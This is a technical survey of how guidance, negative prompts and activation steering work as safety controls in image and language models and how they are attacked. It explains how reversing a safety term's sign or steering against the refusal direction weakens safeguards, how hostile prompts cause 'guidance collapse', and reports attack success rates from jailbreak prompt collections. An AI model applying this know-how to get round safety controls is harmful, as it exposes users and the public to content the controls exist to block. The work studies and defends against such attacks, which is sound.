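# Inference-time steering controls as safety tools and attack surfaces: guidance, negative prompts and activation steering

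## How guidance, negative prompts and activation steering work

An inference-time control changes what a trained AI model produces while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Classifier-free guidance, the most common one in image generation, sets how strongly a model follows its prompt. A negative prompt is text describing what the image should avoid. Activation steering adds a list of numbers to a language model's internal state to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Providers use these controls to keep models within safety limits. The same arithmetic with a different sign, strength or target can weaken those limits, so each control is also a possible point of attack.

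Inference-time controls appeal to providers mostly for practical reasons. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* that image models learn from more web data than anyone can fully clean, and that retraining a model after removing the bad data is often impractical. Editing the weights of a finished model takes fewer resources, but it can damage unrelated concepts and is hard to reverse after release. With an inference-time control, a provider can add or remove concepts to suppress without changing the model.

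### From noise to an image

Most of the image models discussed here are diffusion models, which learn to make images by learning to remove noise. During training, the software takes a real image and mixes it with random noise:

noisy image = √k × image + √(1 − k) × noise

The number k runs from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and predicts the added noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. *Diffusion Models* (Maleki and Pourmoazemi, 2025) gives the full derivation.

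Generation runs the process backwards. The software starts with pure random noise, the network predicts the noise in it, and the software subtracts a small part of that prediction. Many samplers then mix in a little fresh noise. The result goes back into the network, and the cycle repeats until an image is left. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) describes the work as many small steps because recovering a clean image in a single subtraction is extremely hard. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, takes 50 steps by default, according to the *Text-to-image* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's Diffusers software library. It takes these steps on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels.

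A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which the network takes as an extra input when it predicts the noise. Two different prompts therefore produce different noise predictions for the same half-finished image. Guidance relies entirely on the difference between such predictions.

Many newer models use flow matching, a related method in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed at which the image should move away from noise) instead of the noise itself. *VSF* (2025) shows that the guidance formula stays the same.

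### Classifier-free guidance

A model that merely takes the prompt as an input often follows it loosely. An earlier remedy, classifier guidance, used a second network that recognised image classes and nudged each step towards the wanted class. Developers had to train that classifier specially on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for it. They trained one network and blanked out the condition at random in a share of the training examples, so that the network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each generation step they ran the network both ways and combined the two predictions. In the form most software now uses, the rule is:

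guided = unconditional + scale × (conditional − unconditional)

The conditional prediction uses the prompt, and the unconditional one uses an empty prompt. The guidance scale sets how far to move along the line from the unconditional prediction to the conditional one. At 0 the model ignores the prompt, at 1 it makes its ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 it moves past that prediction along the same line (*Generative Models*, 2026).

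One number makes the overshoot visible. A real prediction is an array of thousands of values; suppose that for one of them the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.5. With a scale of 7.5, the default in the Stable Diffusion pipeline, the guided value is

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45

2.45 is far outside the range between 0.2 and 0.5. The software treats it as the predicted noise and subtracts a fraction of it, so the prompt's influence on this step is several times what the network predicted.

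Bayes' rule explains why the difference between the two noise predictions points towards the prompt. The probability that a prompt fits an image is proportional to the probability of the image given the prompt, divided by the probability of the image overall. On a log scale that ratio becomes a subtraction, and the difference between the predictions approximates its slope, which is the direction that makes the image fit the prompt better. Ho and Salimans caution that this interpretation holds for perfect predictions, but the difference between two imperfect network outputs need not be the slope of any classifier. The formula is therefore a well-motivated heuristic, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee what a large guidance scale will produce.

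Higher guidance scales make images follow the prompt more closely but reduce their variety. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three neighbouring clusters of points, each representing a class. As guidance increases, the samples of each class move away from the other classes and concentrate in a smaller region. Very high scales also degrade the image. Maleki and Pourmoazemi list washed-out texture, drifting brightness and "attribute leakage", in which guidance for one attribute disrupts others. Attribute leakage matters for safety because steering an image away from nudity, for example, may alter unrelated parts of it.

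The scale can also change during generation. Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4* documents a model that by default uses a scale of 7.0 for 45 steps, then 3.0 for the last three. Hugging Face's *Guiders* describes the library's general guidance settings, which let the person running the model limit guidance to part of the process. A provider who specifies a strength therefore also has to specify when it applies.

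The same number can also mean different things in different software. Ho and Salimans wrote their formula as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, so their w of 6.5 equals a scale of 7.5. Hugging Face optionally supports an older form, in which a setting of 7.5 equals 8.5 in the default form. Guidance turns on above 1 in the Stable Diffusion pipeline, but in a newer pipeline that Hugging Face documents, a negative prompt takes effect above 0. A rule such as "users may not exceed 7.5" therefore needs to specify the convention.

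### Negative prompts

Writing "no blood" in an ordinary prompt is unreliable, since models that link images and text handle negation badly. Users found another way. They put a description of the unwanted content into the slot that the empty prompt had occupied, and the model moved away from it. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) cites a 2023 account of the trick by Woolf. The formula becomes:

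guided = negative + scale × (conditional − negative)

Suppose the prediction for the negative prompt is 0.4 in the example above. The result is then

0.4 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 1.15

in place of 2.45. If the negative prediction were 0.6, beyond the conditional one, the result would be −0.15, and the step would push this value in the opposite direction.

Rearranging the formula shows where the "negative" comes from:

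guided = scale × conditional + (1 − scale) × negative

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the negative prompt has a weight of −6.5. At a scale of 1, the weight is zero and the negative prompt has no effect, which is why the Stable Diffusion pipeline ignores it when guidance is off. Between 0 and 1, the weight would be positive, and the formula would blend the unwanted content in. Because the negative prompt's strength depends on the guidance scale, anyone who can lower the scale can weaken the prompt without editing its text.

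Jain and colleagues describe a second property of the formula. It uses the negative prediction twice, as the starting point and as the prediction to move away from. With an empty prompt, the starting point is neutral, but with a negative prompt it is the model's own prediction for the unwanted content. Suppression then depends entirely on how far the formula moves the result from that starting point.

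### Activation steering in a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, then draws a token and appends it to the text. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1.5 to the second score raises its token's probability from 24% to 59%, so modest changes to the scores before the draw can redirect a text. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the guidance formula directly to the logits, an example of guided decoding.

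Activation steering works deeper inside the model. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. The values at any point in the stack are the model's activations, and the vector after the last layer determines the logits. Research on these vectors relies on the empirical finding that some traits of the output, such as flattery or a readiness to refuse, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of activations.

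Steering shifts an activation along such a direction:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the strength and the sign, and h' is the activation that the rest of the model receives.

A common way to obtain v is to subtract one average activation from another. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions in which one answer expressed a trait and the other its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, changing only the answer letter, and recorded the activation at that letter. They then subtracted the second recording from the first and averaged the differences over all questions. Because the two texts are otherwise identical, most of the resulting difference should relate to the trait.

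Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If the average activation is (0.9, 0.1) with the trait and (0.5, 0.7) without it, the steering vector v is the difference, (0.4, −0.6). Steering with α = 1.5 changes a new activation of (1.0, 0.2) to (1.6, −0.7), shifting it towards the trait, while α = −1.5 changes it to (0.4, 1.1), shifting it away. Swapping the two sets of examples when building v has the same effect as changing the sign of α.

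The choice of layer matters because a vector built at one layer may have no meaning at another, and because later layers transform the added vector. Researchers find the layer by trial. Li and colleagues steered at every layer in turn with α at −1, 0 and +1 on harmless prompts, and kept the range of layers where the model's behaviour changed. In their main tests α ran from −1.5 to 1.5. These values are meaningful only for a given vector, because if v were twice as long, half the α would give the same shift. Doubling α doesn't reliably double the change in behaviour, because the layers between the steered layer and the output are not linear, and a large enough shift makes the model produce nonsense.

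### What the controls have in common

Each of these methods computes a difference between two predictions or two sets of activations, then adds a multiple of it to the model's own predictions or activations. Classifier-free guidance compares predictions with and without the prompt. If there is a negative prompt, the second prediction is conditioned on it instead. Activation steering compares average activations on two sets of examples. Whoever sets the sign, the strength or the two things compared decides whether the control suppresses a concept or promotes it. For example, a description of violent imagery acts as a safety filter when used as a negative prompt, but requests that imagery when used as a positive prompt. Similarly, a vector along what researchers call the refusal direction makes a model refuse more when its multiplier α is positive, and usually makes it refuse less when α is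 negative.

Guidance and activation steering compute the difference at different times. Guidance recomputes it at every step from the prompt and the half-finished image, so the user's wording changes the size and direction of the push. A basic steering vector is fixed before the user types anything. The prompt changes h but not αv, so a harmless question receives the same push as a dangerous one. Users have less influence over such a vector, but the provider has to accept its side effects on every input unless it limits when steering applies.

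### Who can reach which control

The provider runs the model, the developer builds a product on it, and the end user uses the product. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can take all three roles at once. The settings usually available to each role are as follows.

| Who | Image guidance | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| End user | The prompt; also the scale or negative prompt if the product has a field for it | Nothing, unless the product offers a control |
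| Developer | Whatever settings the provider's interface accepts | Only what the provider's interface accepts |
| Provider | Every term in the formula, including a fixed safety term | Vector, layer, sign and strength |
| Holder of open weights | Everything, including removal of the original settings | Everything, including new vectors built from scratch |

End users have more control than their row in the table suggests. Even when a product hides every setting, the user writes the prompt, which the model uses to make the conditional prediction, one of the two predictions the formula compares. Researchers distinguish black-box attacks, which use only prompts and outputs, from white-box attacks, which need the model's weights. Jain and colleagues cite both kinds of attack on image models.

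Models also differ in which controls they expose. The Stable Diffusion pipeline accepts a guidance scale and a negative prompt. Ideogram 4 accepts a scale but no negative prompt, because its unconditional prediction comes from a separate network whose text input is zeroed. The Hugging Face pipeline for FLUX.2, a recent model series from Black Forest Labs, also accepts a scale but no negative prompt, though it handles guidance differently. Running a network twice per step roughly doubles the computation, so developers often train a "distilled" model to imitate the guided output in a single pass. Hugging Face's *Flux2* describes the guidance scale as a number fed into the main model and notes that variants distilled to run in very few steps ignore it.

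With open weights, such omissions are only defaults, because other software can supply the missing control. DiffSynth-Studio, another software library, offers both a negative prompt and a second, conventional guidance scale for FLUX.2. Separate safety components are also only defaults. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker, a classifier that inspects each finished image and withholds those it flags. When Schramowski and colleagues tested lexica.art, a public image-generation website, with examples they knew the checker would withhold, the site produced them, apparently without restriction and without users having to change any setting.

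A provider that hosts its model has more control over the settings, because they stay on its own servers. But the guidance formula has only one place for a negative prompt. If the provider puts its description of unsafe content there and also lets users write a negative prompt, the user's text replaces the provider's unless the software joins the two. Schramowski and colleagues avoid this conflict with safety guidance, which gives unsafe content a separate, third prediction.

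### Measuring whether a control works

Tests of these controls often use two rates. The attack success rate, which some papers call the compliance rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer or image. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Both rates are necessary to judge a model, because one that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Image models seldom refuse outright, so the effect on harmless requests more often appears as poorer image quality or a looser match to the prompt, which researchers measure separately.

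Both rates depend on the judge. Li and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify each response as safe, jailbroken (the attack worked) or incomprehensible. The last category is needed because a steering vector strong enough to scramble the text also lowers the attack success rate, which could be misread as making the model safer. For images, the judge is often a classifier trained to detect specific content such as nudity, so it will miss other harms.

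An attack success rate depends on the harmful requests used to measure it and on the attacker's level of access. A control may work against plain requests but fail against ones that an attacker has reworded to get past it. The measured rate also varies by chance, especially in small samples. With 100 requests and a true rate near 50%, it is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

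## Adding safety guidance to an image model

Safety guidance steers an image model away from the provider's fixed description of unsafe content. Schramowski and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as Safe Latent Diffusion, an addition to Stable Diffusion that needs no retraining or separate classifier. It uses what the model learned about nudity, violence and similar content from its training images. Newer methods do the same but vary the strength of the steering during generation, according to how much unwanted content seems to be present.

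### Safe Latent Diffusion step by step

At each step, Safe Latent Diffusion runs the network a third time, conditioned on the description of unsafe content. The default description lists 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "weapons" and "cruelty", and was inspired by the content policies of services such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. A provider can change what the control covers by editing the list.

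The third prediction enters the guidance formula through a safety term:

guided = unconditional + scale × (conditional − unconditional − safety term)

safety term = μ × (unsafe − unconditional)

The software chooses μ separately for each of the thousands of numbers in a prediction. It first subtracts the unsafe value from the conditional value. If the result is at or above a threshold, μ is zero and the number keeps its ordinary guided value. If the result is below the threshold, the software multiplies its size by a safety scale and caps the product at 1. (The paper's printed formula has "max" where its text describes a cap, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the text.)

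In the earlier example, the unconditional value was 0.2, the conditional value was 0.5, and a guidance scale of 7.5 gave 2.45. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, the safety scale is 1,000 and the unsafe value is 0.4. The conditional value is higher by 0.1, which is above the threshold, so the result stays at 2.45. If the unsafe value is 0.6 instead, the difference is −0.1, the product is 100, and the cap reduces it to 1. The safety term is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the guided value is

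0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55

A negative prompt would have changed the value in both cases, to 1.15 and −0.15. Safety guidance is more selective because it acts only on the numbers that pass the threshold test.

Because of the cap, the safety scale can be set in the thousands without the artefacts that a very high guidance scale causes. Raising it only lowers the difference at which the correction reaches full strength, from 0.005 at a scale of 200 to 0.0002 at 5,000. If a prompt reproduced the unsafe prediction exactly, the difference and μ would both be zero, and no correction would be applied.

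Two further mechanisms control timing. During a warm-up period the software applies no correction, so that the image's overall composition can form first. Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps out of about 50. Momentum then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. The software maintains a running average of past safety terms:

new average = decay × old average + (1 − decay) × current safety term

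It multiplies this average by the momentum scale and adds the result to the next safety term. The average also builds up during the warm-up, which helps remove unsafe content that formed before the correction began.

The researchers proposed four configurations, and the last two columns of the table give their test results. FID, or Fréchet inception distance, measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of a reference set, and lower is better.

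| Configuration | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Momentum decay | Judged inappropriate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

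The Weak configuration usually removes superficial blood splatters but leaves severe injuries. It may suppress nudity in a plainly pornographic image but leave it in an oil painting. That might suit an adult artist but not a product for children. On nude images, Medium tended to add something like a bikini, while Strong and Max added something closer to a dress.

### The test on real prompts

The percentages in the table come from I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a test set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues collected them by searching Lexica, a public collection of such prompts, for 26 keywords and phrases covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time,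 so a filter for bad words would have missed most of the prompts that led to these images.

The researchers generated ten images per prompt in each configuration. They checked each image with Q16, a classifier that detects many kinds of inappropriate content, and NudeNet, which they used only to detect exposed genitalia. They counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

A plain negative prompt cut the share of flagged images to 18%. Only the Strong and Max configurations of Safe Latent Diffusion did better, and Max often altered images about as heavily as a negative prompt did. Strong is the best case for the method because it was also meant to keep changes small.

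The 9% result for Max is a poor measure of remaining harm because Q16 also flags some unobjectionable images. The researchers estimate its false-positive rate at roughly 9%, so most of the images flagged for Max may be harmless. The test could hardly have shown a lower figure even if every image were harmless.

The drop in the average rate from 39% to 9% also hides how often the worst prompts still produce inappropriate images. The researchers estimated that if a user tried 25 of the prompts, the worst one would produce inappropriate images 96% of the time without safety guidance, 72% under Strong and 60% under Max.

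Another experiment tested whether the control reduced a bias in the model. The researchers combined the names of 50 countries with the word "body" and generated 100 images for each. More than 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The Strong configuration reduced these figures to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average. Countries with higher rates without the control still tended to have higher rates with it (rank correlation 0.52), so the control reduced the bias but did not remove it.

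FID rose from 14.43 to 18.76 as the configurations became stronger, which suggests some loss of quality on ordinary prompts, but a user study found no such loss. Depending on the configuration, 62% to 64% of users judged the image with safety guidance to be as good as the original or better, and 59% to 61% said the same of its match to the prompt. These figures count ties in favour of safety guidance, so they would exceed 50% even if users had no preference. The study is therefore good evidence against a large loss in quality, but only weak evidence for the slight preference for guided images that Schramowski and colleagues infer from it.

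### The reversal warning

Schramowski and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the guidance direction to obtain a model that generates mainly inappropriate images, but they report no experiment testing this. The safety term in the formula would change sign, so the model would move towards the content that the provider had listed for suppression.

Only someone who controls the generation software can make this change. For a hosted service, the main danger is a misconfigured or exposed setting. Someone running an open-weight model could just as easily delete the safeguard.

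Safety guidance can suppress unsafe content or, if reversed, promote it, because the model has learned what such content looks like. The researchers therefore advise against removing all unsafe material from the training data, since guidance relies on what the model learned from it. Their results support combining some filtering with guidance. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data, adding safety guidance reduced nudity further by suppressing some of what the filter missed. Filtering also limits how much unsafe content reversed guidance could produce.

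The paper also acknowledges that the technique could be used for censorship. A user sees only the finished image and can't tell that a third prediction shaped it, so the paper urges everyone who deploys the technique to state which content they suppress.

### From fixed to adaptive strength

A fixed negative prompt is applied with the same multiplier whether or not the unwanted content is present. A high multiplier distorts harmless images, while a low one can be overcome by a determined attacker. Safe Latent Diffusion partly addresses this with its threshold test, but the test is applied to individual numbers at a single step and doesn't estimate whether the image as a whole is becoming unsafe.

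Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, explained the flaw and derived a guidance strength that varies. Guidance pulls an image towards a prompt most strongly when the image is far from matching it, which is useful. Reversing the sign pushes the image away from an unwanted concept, but the push is also strongest when the image is far from that concept and needs no correction. It should instead be strong near the concept and vanish elsewhere.

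To get this behaviour, they started from the images the model should produce. If p is the probability that an image contains the unwanted concept, the model should generate each image in proportion to its ordinary probability times 1 − p. The guidance formula that follows from this target has a strength of

strength = base strength × p / (1 − p)

With a base strength of 1, a probability p of 1% gives a strength of about 0.01, 50% gives 1, and 99% gives 99. The control is therefore almost off for unrelated images. But when p is close to 100%, a small error in it causes a large change in strength, so the software has to limit the range of p.

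The software estimates p without a separate classifier. At each step, it has one prediction that assumes the unwanted concept and one that does not. After the sampler produces the next noisy image, the software raises p if that image is closer to the unwanted prediction and lowers it otherwise, so p reflects the evidence accumulated over the steps so far.

Koulischer and colleagues tested dynamic negative guidance mainly on small models that generate handwritten digits (MNIST) or tiny photographs in ten categories (CIFAR10), trying to stop each model from generating one category. At high levels of safety, it preserved image quality and the balance of the remaining categories better than negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion did for all four CIFAR10 categories shown. The evidence for text prompts was much weaker. They tried five prompts on Stable Diffusion 2, including one for an English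 breakfast with "an egg" as the unwanted content. When the negative prompt instead described an unrelated skyline, dynamic negative guidance left the breakfast nearly unchanged, while ordinary negative prompting altered it. However, they did not use a detector to check whether the egg had been removed, and the experiment involved no unsafe content.

### Concept Removal Guidance

Text prompts make p hard to estimate, because "everything except nudity" is not a category with a clear distribution of its own. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, replaced the probability with a score for how strongly the unwanted concept is present. They compute it from the same three noise predictions that Safe Latent Diffusion uses:

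score = (distance from conditional to unconditional)² − (distance from conditional to unsafe)²

The score is high when the prompt has moved the prediction far from the neutral one and close to the unsafe one. With the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 from the earlier example, it is 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08. If the unsafe value were −0.1, the score would be 0.3² − 0.6² = −0.27, which suggests that the prompt is not moving the prediction toward the unsafe one.

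The full estimate adds up the weighted scores of earlier steps and includes a look-ahead term, based on the clean image that the model would predict from the current noisy one. When the researchers gave the look-ahead term a small weight, attack success on one test set was 39%, compared with 16% at the weight they chose.

The provider sets a threshold for the estimate. Below it, the software leaves the prompt's prediction unchanged. Above it, the software makes the smallest change to the prediction that brings the estimate back to the threshold:

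new conditional = conditional − ω × (unsafe − unconditional)

ω = (estimate − threshold) / (k × squared length of (unsafe − unconditional))

Here k is the weight of the look-ahead term. The estimate changes in proportion to the prediction, so one formula gives the correction without trial and error. In the one-number example, with no earlier steps and a threshold of zero, the correction moves the conditional value from 0.5 to 0.4, halfway between the neutral 0.2 and the unsafe 0.6. In their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Choi and colleagues multiplied the correction by 1.8, which would give 0.32 in this example and leave a safety margin.

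They tested the method on four published collections of prompts that automated attacks had optimised to produce nudity: Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnAtk and MMA-Diffusion. Some of these attacks used a model's internal predictions to find the prompts, but anyone who can enter a prompt can use the ones they found. An attack counted as a success when NudeNet gave the image a score above 0.6. The attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were as follows.

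| Control | Ring-A-Bell (three versions) | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90–93% | 85% | 66% | 95% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 69–80% | 79% | 51% | 89% |
| Negative prompt | 17–21% | 34% | 18% | 45% |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 20–22% | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1–2% | 3% | 6% | 16% |

Safe Latent Diffusion did far worse on these prompts than on I2P, and its Medium configuration was barely distinguishable from no control. Success on I2P, which contains ordinary users' prompts, was a poor predictor of success against prompts built to defeat safeguards.

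Concept Removal Guidance also changed harmless images the least. The researchers generated images from 1,000 ordinary captions and measured their FID relative to images from the unprotected model. The FID was 36 for Concept Removal Guidance, 52 for the negative prompt and 63 for Safe Latent Diffusion at Max. These values are not comparable with the earlier ones, which use a different reference set. On two newer models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, attack success was 2% to 9% on the three collections tested.

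The researchers chose the words of their negative prompt in a way that favours the method. They measured which words scored highest on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the collections on which they then reported results. When they instead used eight keywords written by the language model Grok, attack success rose from 3% to 5% on P4D and from 16% to 27% on MMA-Diffusion. The method still did better than a plain negative prompt, but its lowest attack success rates depend partly on well-chosen words.

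The comparison with dynamic negative guidance also depends on tuning, because each method can be made safer by altering more harmless images. Choi and colleagues reimplemented dynamic negative guidance with a different approximation for text prompts and raised one of its sensitivity settings to 1.5. With that setting at 2.0, the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attacks fell to 8%, half the rate for Concept Removal Guidance in the main test, though harmless images matched their prompts slightly less well. Concept Removal Guidance also reached 8% with its threshold at zero, but its FID on harmless images rose from 36 to 52.

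The control also covers only the concepts in its description. When the description covered only nudity, 87% to 91% of attacks aimed at violent images still succeeded, so a provider can't treat a good result on nudity as evidence about other harms. A version that handled both concepts cut those rates to between 22% and 26% and remained effective against nudity, but it took longer because the second concept requires an extra prediction.

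Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, updated the negative prompt during generation instead of fixing it in advance. At ten of the 50 steps, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, received a preview of the image and generated a new negative prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this left harmless images much closer to the originals than a fixed negative prompt did. At a guidance strength of 15, however, the fixed prompt was safer: 5% of P4D attacks succeeded against it, compared with 23% against the dynamic prompts. Generation time rose from 8 seconds to almost 30.

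### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a decision layer to an existing safeguard rather than introducing a new form of guidance. The researchers applied it to Safe Latent Diffusion and to SAFREE, a method that filters unsafe meaning out of the numerical form of the prompt. They argue that one description of unsafe content is usually used for too many purposes: to define what to avoid, detect whether it is present, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. This works poorly when harmful and harmless content overlap, as in a prompt for an underwear advertisement.

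At each step, the software chooses one of three actions. "Suppress" applies an extra correction away from the unsafe content. "Balance" applies that correction after removing the part that would damage the prompt's harmless content. "Release" applies no extra correction and leaves the original safeguard's step in place.

The software chooses a correction by comparing directions, which for Safe Latent Diffusion it derives from the three noise predictions already available. It rules out any correction that fits the harmless content too poorly or overlaps with it too much, then picks the remaining one with the strongest support from the evidence of unsafe content. If none remains, it applies no correction. After 72% of the steps, the correction starts to fade, since late changes are more likely to damage detail than to remove unsafe content.

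On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the addition cut attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 88% to 17% for Safe Latent Diffusion and from 60% to 17% for SAFREE. With 1,000 prompts, the uncertainty is about ±2 percentage points. Five doctoral students who did not know which method had made each image judged 15% and 13% of the images unsafe, so the result doesn't depend only on NudeNet. The researchers also fixed the settings on separate data before testing, which avoids the overlap between tuning and testing in the work on Concept Removal Guidance.

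The gains were smaller on CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of unsafe content. For SAFREE, the average share of images judged unsafe fell from 15% to 9% according to the automatic classifier, but only from 13% to 11% according to human raters. For Safe Latent Diffusion, the share that human raters judged unsafe fell from 18% to 12%. A provider should therefore expect smaller improvements across all categories than those on nudity attacks.

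### What the adaptive methods cost

No published test directly compares Concept Removal Guidance with Decoupled Safety Control. But a rough comparison is possible because their studies both used MMA-Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reported similar attack success rates for the unprotected model (95% and 96%).

| Control | What it needs | Generation time | Attack success, MMA-Diffusion | Stable Diffusion versions tested against attacks |
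|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | A description | No increase | 45% | 1.4, SDXL, 3 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | A description, a third prediction and careful tuning | About 50% more | 14% | 1.4, SDXL, 3 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | A description, a third prediction and a threshold | 50% more | 16% | 1.4, SDXL, 3 |
| Decoupled Safety Control on SAFREE | SAFREE and the decision layer | 3% more than SAFREE alone | 17% | 1.4, 3 |

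The 3% figure looks small because SAFREE already accounts for most of the added time. Choi and colleagues found that SAFREE alone took 46% longer than the unprotected model, so the full combination probably takes about as long as Concept Removal Guidance. On this collection, the three adaptive methods' results are too close to rank across different studies. Concept Removal Guidance has the clearest results on the other collections and works without a second safeguard. Decoupled Safety Control has better evidence from human judges and suits a provider that already runs SAFREE or Safe Latent Diffusion, but the researchers did not release code with the paper.

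*Signed Rectified Flow* (Liao, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives adaptive guidance a firmer mathematical basis. It derives a varying guidance strength for flow-matching models and proves that, under ideal conditions, generation never enters regions where unwanted images dominate. Real software takes finite steps with imperfect predictions, so it has to cap the strength and loses the guarantee. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method reduced attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 15.2% to 6.3%. Those percentages match 12 and 5 images out of 79, a commonly used subset size, so the gain may amount to seven images. The method also requires training two small sets of additional weights, one on safe outputs and one on unsafe outputs, so it loses the main practical advantage of an inference-time control, which is avoiding training.

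*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes a different method, which generates a group of images together, trains a lightweight classifier during generation to recognise the unwanted ones, and uses it to resample the group. A provider can bring the result closer to the intended distribution by using more computation.

### Negative guidance on distilled models

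All of these methods need separate predictions for the prompt, for no prompt and for the unsafe description. Many current models are distilled to avoid that extra computation. FLUX.2 still takes a guidance scale but no negative prompt. Black Forest Labs' help page *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, last updated in June 2026, advises users to describe what they want instead, such as an empty street rather than "no people". That helps cooperative users, but a provider can't enforce a safety rule by asking users to phrase their requests positively.

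A guidance setting, such as the scale of 4 in the official example in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, does not mean that a model accepts negative guidance. DiffSynth-Studio can add negative guidance to FLUX.2, but the tests of the adaptive methods did not include that model, and their thresholds would need to be recalibrated for it. The best settings can vary widely between models. For Concept Removal Guidance, the best look-ahead weight was 16 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,024 on Stable Diffusion 3.

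Safety guidance is also harder to add to models distilled to run in very few steps, usually one to eight, with classifier-free guidance switched off. If a developer forces it back on, the image may show features of both the positive and negative prompts instead of excluding the unwanted ones, according to *VSF*. Four steps also leave little time to detect and correct an unwanted concept, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion uses up to 15 steps for its warm-up alone.

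A provider that wants safety guidance can choose an undistilled model where one exists, though it will generate images more slowly. *Z-Image* documents one with full classifier-free guidance, alongside a faster distilled version, Z-Image-Turbo, that runs without it. A provider can also apply the negative prompt inside the network's attention layers, which control how strongly each part of the image draws on each part of the prompt. *VSF* does this by flipping the sign of the negative prompt's contribution, and it generates images in under three seconds with few-step models. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) also works in the attention layers, mainly to improve image quality. Both methods restore a form of negative guidance to distilled models, but they were designed for prompt-following and quality. A provider would have to test them against hostile prompts before relying on them for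 safety.

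## Testing whether image guidance holds against hostile prompts and user settings

Every form of guidance works by subtracting one prediction from another, so it weakens when the two predictions are nearly the same. A hostile prompt can make them similar, and so can earlier training that made the model forget a concept. User settings can also change the strength of the prompt relative to the safeguard. Safety guidance may pass a test on ordinary prompts despite any of these weaknesses.

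### Guidance collapse

Jain and colleagues studied why a negative prompt can fail against prompts built to defeat it. They assumed an attacker who can send any prompt to the model but can't see its weights. They call the failure guidance collapse, and it follows from the negative-prompt formula in two lines:

guided = negative + scale × (conditional − negative)

if conditional = negative, then guided = negative + scale × 0 = negative

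Suppose both predictions are 0.5. The result at a scale of 7.5 is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.5, and it is still 0.5 at a scale of 20 or 100. So when the two predictions are equal, the software follows the description of the unwanted content as if it were the prompt.

Suppression weakens well before the conditional and negative predictions are equal. The guided result lies at a distance of scale × gap from the negative prediction, where the gap is the size of the difference between the two predictions. In the earlier example, with values of 0.5 and 0.4, that distance was 0.75. With 0.5 and 0.48 at the same scale, it is only 0.15. A prompt can avoid every forbidden word, or be nearly nonsense, and still weaken suppression by producing a prediction close to the negative one.

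Jain and colleagues measured the gap at each generation step for ordinary prompts and for hostile ones from the Ring-A-Bell collection. The gap was consistently smaller for hostile prompts, and fell below 1.0 in 39% of cases, compared with 10% for ordinary prompts. This is good evidence that hostile prompts push the model towards collapse, but collapse may not explain every successful attack, since most of the measurements for hostile prompts were also above 1.0.

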